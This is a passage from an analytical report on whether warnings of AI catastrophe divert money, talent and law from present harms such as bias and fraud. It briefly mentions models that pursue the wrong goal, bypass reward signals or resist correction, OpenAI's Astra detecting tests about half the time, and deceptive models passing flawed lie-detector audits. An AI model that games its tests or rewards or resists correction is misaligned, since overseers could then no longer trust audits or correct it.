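Warnings of catastrophe have attracted a lot of money. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave roughly $540 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, although some of these figures are estimates and the totals count some money twice. By comparison, Humanity AI, a programme ten foundations started in October 2025, will spend $500 million over five years (an average of $100 million a year) on AI's effects on work, democracy, education and other parts of life, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Its first pooled grants came to just over $18 million, including $10 million for a later open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

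A funding gap this wide does not show that one side took money from the other. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about $400 million of the 2025 total for AI safety. Most of its money comes from two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If Tuna and Moskovitz had never worried about extinction, they might have spent the money on another of those causes rather than on addressing biased software. Richards and his co-authors also feared that AI would draw attention away from problems such as pandemics and climate change, and that version of the claim is more plausible for Coefficient's money.

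Organisations that work on present harms have also received more money since 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The warnings didn't necessarily cause the increase, since some of these grants may have been in preparation before them, but any expectation that funding would fall was wrong.

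The comparison also leaves out government research budgets, company teams and civil rights organisations, which account for much of the work on fraud and discrimination. Some funding covers both catastrophic risks and present harms. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation's plans for AI safety include AI's effects on young people.

There is much less evidence about talent. Research on discrimination loses someone when a researcher leaves it for alignment, but nobody has followed enough careers to know how often this happens. If 100 people join AI safety and 90 of them would otherwise have worked on advertising software, work on present harms has lost at most ten. Some loss is likely, because higher spending on AI safety gives graduates a reason to choose it. But AI safety is very unlikely to have drawn away most other AI researchers, since the UCL survey found that at most about 12% of AI researchers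 worried most about AI beyond human control. The third claim therefore has no good support on money and remains untested on talent.

### Law and enforcement

Warnings of extinction do not appear to have pushed present harms off the political agenda in late 2023, when such an effect should have appeared. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses. In the same period, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

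The British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is a better example of distraction. Three of its four discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. That division of work is reasonable if the other bodies do their part. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

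Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their study, he wrote that he had concluded more than a year earlier that he was wrong. He thought the worry had proved mistaken both for individual opinions, which the study covers, and for the coalitions that influence policy, which it does not. He argued that since Biden's order, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

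The events of autumn 2026 seem at first to confirm this. Warnings of extinction peaked in September, and eight states sued OpenAI over its chatbot in October. Six companies also signed the White House accord during these weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Governments acted on both catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time.

But the sequence can't show whether the warnings helped the lawsuits, hindered them or made no difference. Florida had already sued in June. A case of this size usually takes months to prepare, so work on the October suits had probably begun before Coxon resigned. The warnings might have encouraged more states to join by making OpenAI unpopular, or they might have delayed the suits by occupying the lawyers.

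The public was also turning against the industry for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March, months before the warnings peaked. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity prices. Attorneys general, many of whom are elected, could also have noticed this discontent.

A more useful test would be to check whether California's lawyers, who are now suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, bring fewer cases about scams or discrimination than before, while other states bring as many as ever. That would be evidence of distraction. For now, the record contradicts the claim that warnings of catastrophe stop governments from dealing with present harms, but it can't rule out delays within particular offices.

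### When worries reinforce each other and when they compete

People who reject the distraction claim often argue that worries about AI reinforce each other, because someone who learns of one possible danger has a reason to ask about others. A politician who first hears about AI through warnings of extinction may then hold a hearing on deepfakes. The first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments fits this argument, since headlines about existential risk also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. The effect was weaker in the third experiment, though. The evidence for reinforcement is therefore not much stronger than the evidence for distraction, and the most likely effect on an individual reader is close to zero.

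The argument also assumes that concern about AI can grow, but a fixed budget can't. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, $8 million of it on present harms, and its board becomes so alarmed about catastrophe that it cuts that share from 80% to 60%. If the budget stays the same, funding for present harms falls by $2 million. If the alarm also leads the board to raise the budget to $15 million, that funding rises by $1 million. The budget has to grow by a third, to about $13.3 million, to make up for the smaller share.

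Legislative time is harder to expand. A committee may have time for hearings on both deepfakes and dangerous models but be able to finish only one AI bill before an election. It then has to choose one subject or put both in the same bill, which would give opponents of either part a reason to block the whole bill.

A regulator with 40 engineers might have to choose between testing hiring programs for discrimination and testing advanced models for hacking ability. After a frightening incident, the agency would probably move some engineers to the models, even if the number of complaints about hiring stayed the same. Separate teams with protected budgets would prevent this, though the agency would then respond more slowly to a real emergency.

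Some people who fear catastrophe make the reverse complaint, that political hostility to work on bias has made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration, so officials dismiss warnings about loss of control before hearing them. Hoes and Gilardi's findings don't address this, because they concern only how headlines about existential risk affect worries about present harms. If the complaint is right, the two causes can damage each other's reputations even when they don't compete for money or time.

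The hardest conflicts to resolve are between remedies. Someone worried about toxic or biased answers may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think that useless. The dispute over open models is even harder to resolve, because a developer can't both publish a model and keep it secret, however much money or time it has.

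## Whether work on present harms reduces catastrophic risk

Making a hiring program fairer doesn't obviously make an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic less likely. But if some work on present harms also protects against catastrophe, people who fear extinction have a reason to support it, even if they consider those harms comparatively small. If such work gives little protection, it still helps people who face fraud or discrimination today, but relying on it to prevent a catastrophe would be dangerous.

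In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) took the optimistic view that issues such as privacy and algorithmic bias are connected to the risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities. Even if they are connected, work on present harms could use up people and money that would have done more to prevent catastrophe elsewhere.

### How it could help

The most direct benefit would come from shared technical methods. The hospital tool that missed most cases of sepsis and the AI agent that ignored the coin each relied on a clue (an earlier prescription, the coin's usual place) that happened to go with the right answer during development. A method for finding such shortcuts could protect patients now and might later reveal that a more powerful system had learned the wrong goal.

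Research of this practical kind is plentiful. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that bypass their own reward signals or resist correction. However, the search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and all online forums, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work, so the review can't show what share of the field is practical.

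Some safeguards can also reduce the risk of several harms at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can produce disinformation, enable cyberattacks and speed up weapons development. A developer who filters the model's output or protects it from theft could reduce all three risks.

Work on present harms could also build institutions before a larger threat appears. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays politics as very slow. If that is right, an agency created after the first disaster will come too late. An agency that already investigates smaller harms would have trained staff, legal powers and some experience of dealing with AI companies.

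Work on present harms, such as incident reporting, could also help reduce catastrophic risk. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. An agency with the power to demand records after a chatbot harmed a child might have been able to demand them after the attack too. Outside testers who examine hiring programs can learn to negotiate access and to notice when a company has prepared its product for the test. Courts that decide whether a company should have foreseen a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user would create precedents for cases about AI agents.

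Finally, concern about present harms could build political support for wider rules. Parents who campaign for safer chatbots could persuade a legislature to require safety tests that also detect more dangerous abilities, even if the parents never think about superintelligence.

### How it could backfire

Work on present harms might take staff from work on catastrophe. An evaluator who spends a year checking whether a chatbot treats ethnic groups fairly can't spend that year checking whether it can help someone make a pathogen. But this is a loss to work on catastrophe only if the evaluator would otherwise have done that work.

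False assurance could do more damage. If a model passes an audit for discrimination, its developer may advertise it as "independently tested", and customers or ministers may not ask what the auditors tested for. Even a test aimed at the right danger can mislead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites research on tools that inspect a model's internal activity to find out whether the model represents a sentence as true. Some of these tools might detect only whether the sentence contains a word like "not". A regulator who used one as a lie detector could approve a deceptive model.

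Remedies for present harms may also fail on more capable systems. To check a hiring program for bias, an auditor can submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This works because the program cannot detect the audit. But OpenAI's model Astra could detect tests about half the time. If a system behaves differently when observed, good audit results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

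Legal remedies depend less on how a model works, since a company can be liable for damage whether its system is a simple scoring program or a superintelligence. But liability deters a company only if the company could pay for the damage and a court would still exist to order payment.

Safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe methods that reduce toxic language but bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a system both private and robust to corrupted data is harder than achieving either alone. A team that fixes one problem without checking for the other could make the product worse overall.

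### How much protection would be enough?

Suppose a year of direct work against catastrophe, such as testing models for the ability to design pathogens, provides one unit of protection against catastrophe, and a year of work on present harms provides *s* units. If *s* is 0.2, five years of work on present harms protect people from catastrophe as much as one year of direct work.

Work on present harms reduces catastrophic risk at any *s* above 0 if the effort would not otherwise have gone into AI safety, but *s* has to exceed 1 if the work displaces an equal amount of direct work.

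A campaigner instead chooses between asking people to prevent catastrophe and asking them to reduce present harms. Suppose the present-harms message attracts *m* times as much effort, and each unit of that effort gives *s* times as much protection from catastrophe as a unit aimed at catastrophe directly. The present-harms message then gives more protection from catastrophe only if *m* × *s* exceeds 1.

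| Situation | Condition | Result if *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The effort is new | *s* > 0 | Helps |
| The effort displaces direct work | *s* > 1 | Hurts |
| The near-term message attracts 3 times the effort | 3 × *s* > 1 | 0.6, so it fails |
| The near-term message attracts 6 times the effort | 6 × *s* > 1 | 1.2, so it succeeds |

Most real cases would combine new effort with displaced effort. Suppose that ten people start working on present harms and that one of them would otherwise have done direct work. With *s* at 0.2, the ten provide 2 units of protection and 1 unit of direct work is lost, for a net gain of 1 unit. If three of them would otherwise have done direct work, 3 units are lost, for a net loss of 1 unit. At this value of *s*, the work reduces protection from catastrophe if more than a fifth of the people would otherwise have done direct work.

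The value of *s* also depends on which catastrophe someone fears. A law that limits police use of facial recognition could make it harder for a government to entrench itself, so *s* might be close to 1 for concentrated power. For people who fear a gradual loss of human influence, keeping officials responsible for automated decisions already addresses the threat directly. The same measures would do little to slow down someone making a pathogen.

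If false assurance outweighs the benefits, *s* is negative, and attracting more people to the work makes things worse. The value of *s* can also change as the work grows, because a country's first office for reporting AI incidents probably adds more than its tenth.

Nobody has measured *s*. Even a very low value wouldn't be an argument against fighting fraud or discrimination, because the calculation includes only protection from catastrophe and leaves out the benefit to the people the work is meant to help.

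### Do near-term messages attract more support?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) provides some evidence about *m* from a test of campaign messages. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risks. The team surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October, using 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

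Each person saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set they chose the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They had to favor some messages over others, whereas on a rating scale they could have called every message important.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

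Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these ideas from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI. They also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, but rose in August 2025 after reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

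These results favour a near-term message but don't provide a value for *m*. They only rank the messages against each other, so even the one that came last may move people to act. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than attending a meeting. A message about jobs could therefore rank first and still produce a weak campaign. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own risk of unemployment with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

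The wording of the messages also affected the results. One message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so better wording might have improved the result for existential risk.

The test also predates the alarm of autumn 2026, which weakens the claim that the public ignores warnings of extinction. But in the polls that followed, more Americans still saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction. Like the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the polls measured opinions, not what people later did.

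The choice of message also affects support among researchers. In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as a fight against extinction may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons. It could also lead the public to think the field deals with nothing else, and make people who reject predictions of extinction resist useful safety measures. They still consider existential risk an important subject for research and policy.

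A popular campaign could still produce weak laws. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could later apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda. But they concede that governments might stop at parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public without making governments any more able to deal with larger threats. In that case *m* would be high and *s* close to zero.

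### What the Delphi panel expected from mitigation

The Delphi study offers a rough idea of how much safeguards in general might achieve. Besides business as usual, its experts considered a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Saeri and colleagues report these average estimates for the second scenario:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with mitigations | Fall from business as usual, in percentage points |
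|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 10 |

Inequality and unemployment also remained at 11%, and environmental harm at 12%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while power centralization fell by only about two-fifths. One panel member called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it. The large fall for competition could also matter for other threats. Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, describes competition as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

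These figures can't show whether work on present harms would produce such reductions, because Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations undefined. They told the panel only to assume that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. They kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts' answers without meaning much to them. One expert may therefore have imagined audits of hiring software while another imagined government inspectors inside the leading AI companies.

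The experts also didn't say which measures would work. The larger falls could mean that some risks are easier to reduce or that people are already reducing them. Some falls could also be larger because a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%.

Slattery's reasoning suggests the most important measures may have little to do with present harms. In MIT Sloan's press release on the study, he says competition leaves AI companies and governments with limited incentives to slow down or invest in safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary. A ban on deepfakes in one country wouldn't change those incentives much.

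### Proposals for joint work

If the two kinds of work can support each other, their researchers might achieve more together, but they rarely collaborate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified researchers as working on safety, on ethics or on both, and found that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same category. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics.

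The divide is less absolute than it looks from those figures. When Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Many researchers are evidently interested in both subjects, even if they seldom write with people from the other side.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the disagreement. The labels can refer to how advanced an AI system is, how far in the future its effects occur, how certain those effects are, or how extreme. Facial recognition, for instance, is a present technology that could permanently change what people expect of privacy, so research on that possibility fits neither label.

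Prunkl and Whittlestone show how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" lead to misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. They disagreed less about timing than about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today. Prunkl and Whittlestone also worry that a choice between "now" and "the distant future" leads researchers to neglect what AI might do to particular industries over the next five to ten years.

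Better labels would help people see what they actually disagree about, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A foundation that understood all four distinctions would still have to decide whether to spend its money on a harm that is certain or one that is extreme.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way to act without settling that question. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who can't agree on principles agree on a practical result. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. Similarly, two people could back the same bill to limit AI surveillance, one because police misuse it today and the other because a future government could use it to fix its own values in place forever.

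Stix and Maas think this could work for rules on disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that others might misuse. They argue that a divided field loses influence because politicians come to see it as a set of rival interest groups. They contrast the nanotechnology researchers who quarrelled in public in the early 2000s with the scientists who united against missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Three historical cases, two of them successes, illustrate the argument but hardly prove it. The scientists who opposed missile defences may also have found it easier to unite because they agreed on a specific policy.

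Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement that avoids the underlying dispute can break down when a new question exposes it. For example, two groups that both support outside tests of AI models could disagree over whether developers should publish the models for independent researchers to examine. A quick agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome would be a vague statement that AI developers should act responsibly, because everyone could sign it without changing anything. Stix and Maas therefore want any agreement to name a concrete measure, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

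Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. Their 2026 study looks for problems that both communities could work on, without trying to unite the communities or their values. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to rate how much each paper dealt with the other field's concerns. The model rated 95.4% of the papers as having no substantial engagement. Only 59 papers brought the two fields together in a way that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh considered constructive. The ratings are approximate, because at first they agreed only moderately with the researchers' own.

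The most promising shared problem is deciding what a test of an AI system can prove. Researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics complain that tests often fail to measure what their designers claim. They could also study how safeguards interfere with each other, or how failures spread among many AI systems that are each safe on their own. Both fields would benefit from independent audits and incident reporting. Among the 59 constructive papers, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed this kind of public oversight, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics did.

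The study also suggests that researchers have made little deliberate use of shared technical methods. None of the 59 papers dealt with making models robust to attacks and unusual inputs, while about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field did. The methods may still be useful outside their own field, because an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities can borrow a technique from fairness research without writing about how the two subjects relate.

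Critics on both sides doubt that closer cooperation is worth the effort. Some ethics researchers argue that fears about loss of control assume abilities that current systems often lack, so joint projects would make a mistaken idea look credible. On the other side, Roytburg and Miller describe the complaint that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for engineers to apply when training a model. This is a reasonable objection to some proposals, but not to a bias audit with a defined test and a pass mark.

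Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that cooperation isn't always desirable. They left out goals that may be irreconcilable, and they acknowledge that joint work could sometimes weaken useful rules. In those cases, open conflict or separate work might be better. They also didn't study funding or lobbying, which may cause more of the hostility than disagreements about research do.

### Which harms would the measures of 2026 address?

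Three measures from 2026 show how far protections against present harms and catastrophic risk overlap. California's Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect in January. In September, President Trump and six AI and technology companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. In November, Amodei outlined proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

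| Measure | Main provisions | Harms it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| California's chatbot law | Precautions against content that encourages suicide, reminders for children to take breaks, and a right for injured users to sue | Self-harm and unhealthy dependence on chatbots |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Potentially both kinds, depending on the standards |
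| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training | Mainly catastrophic risks, including loss of control |

California's law creates small versions of two useful institutions. Starting in July 2027, chatbot operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and the right to sue gives courts a reason to examine how companies design their products. But the law doesn't require independent audits or safety tests before release, so it includes only some of what Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for in such laws.

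The accord could cover more, because an auditor inside a company might examine both a chatbot's effect on children and the security of an unreleased model. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, a month before the minimum standards are due. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has decided what a company must do to pass. If the standards are weak, the accord could produce the kind of false assurance that makes *s* negative.

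Amodei's proposals come closest to direct work on catastrophic risk. They include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give evaluators time to look for faults before the model could pass them on to its successor. The wait would not help a woman already rejected by a biased hiring program, although outside testers could also examine the stronger model for discrimination if the law required it.

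### Does the most dangerous training escape these rules?

People who fear loss of control have a serious objection to relying on laws about present harms. Such laws usually apply when a company sells a product or uses it on the public, but the most dangerous system may be one that a company is still training or uses only internally. Laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes or hiring wouldn't have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Christiano's scenario of AI systems that speed up AI research could also take place almost entirely inside a few companies, before there were any customers to complain or products to recall.

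Liability law reaches further, and California is using it to sue OpenAI over the attack even though the model was never on sale. If the state wins, other companies will have a financial reason to watch their internal systems more closely. But a lawsuit begins after the damage, and a company that expects superintelligence within a year may care little about a judgment that could take several years.

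Regulators could instead extend a law on present harms to cover earlier stages of development. A rule that requires companies to report serious incidents could include those that happen during training, and testers who examine finished products could gain access to unfinished ones. Both changes would be easier with an agency and a reporting system already in place. They would still require a separate political decision, and companies would probably resist such an extension more than the original rule, because it would expose their most valuable secrets.

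The objection has less force against other threats. Most fraud, many cyberattacks and government surveillance use already deployed systems, so ordinary product rules and limits on government use can apply to them. Controls on training, by contrast, may not prevent gradual disempowerment. Even if a government inspected every training run and blocked every misaligned model, people could still lose their jobs and political influence to AI systems that had passed every test.
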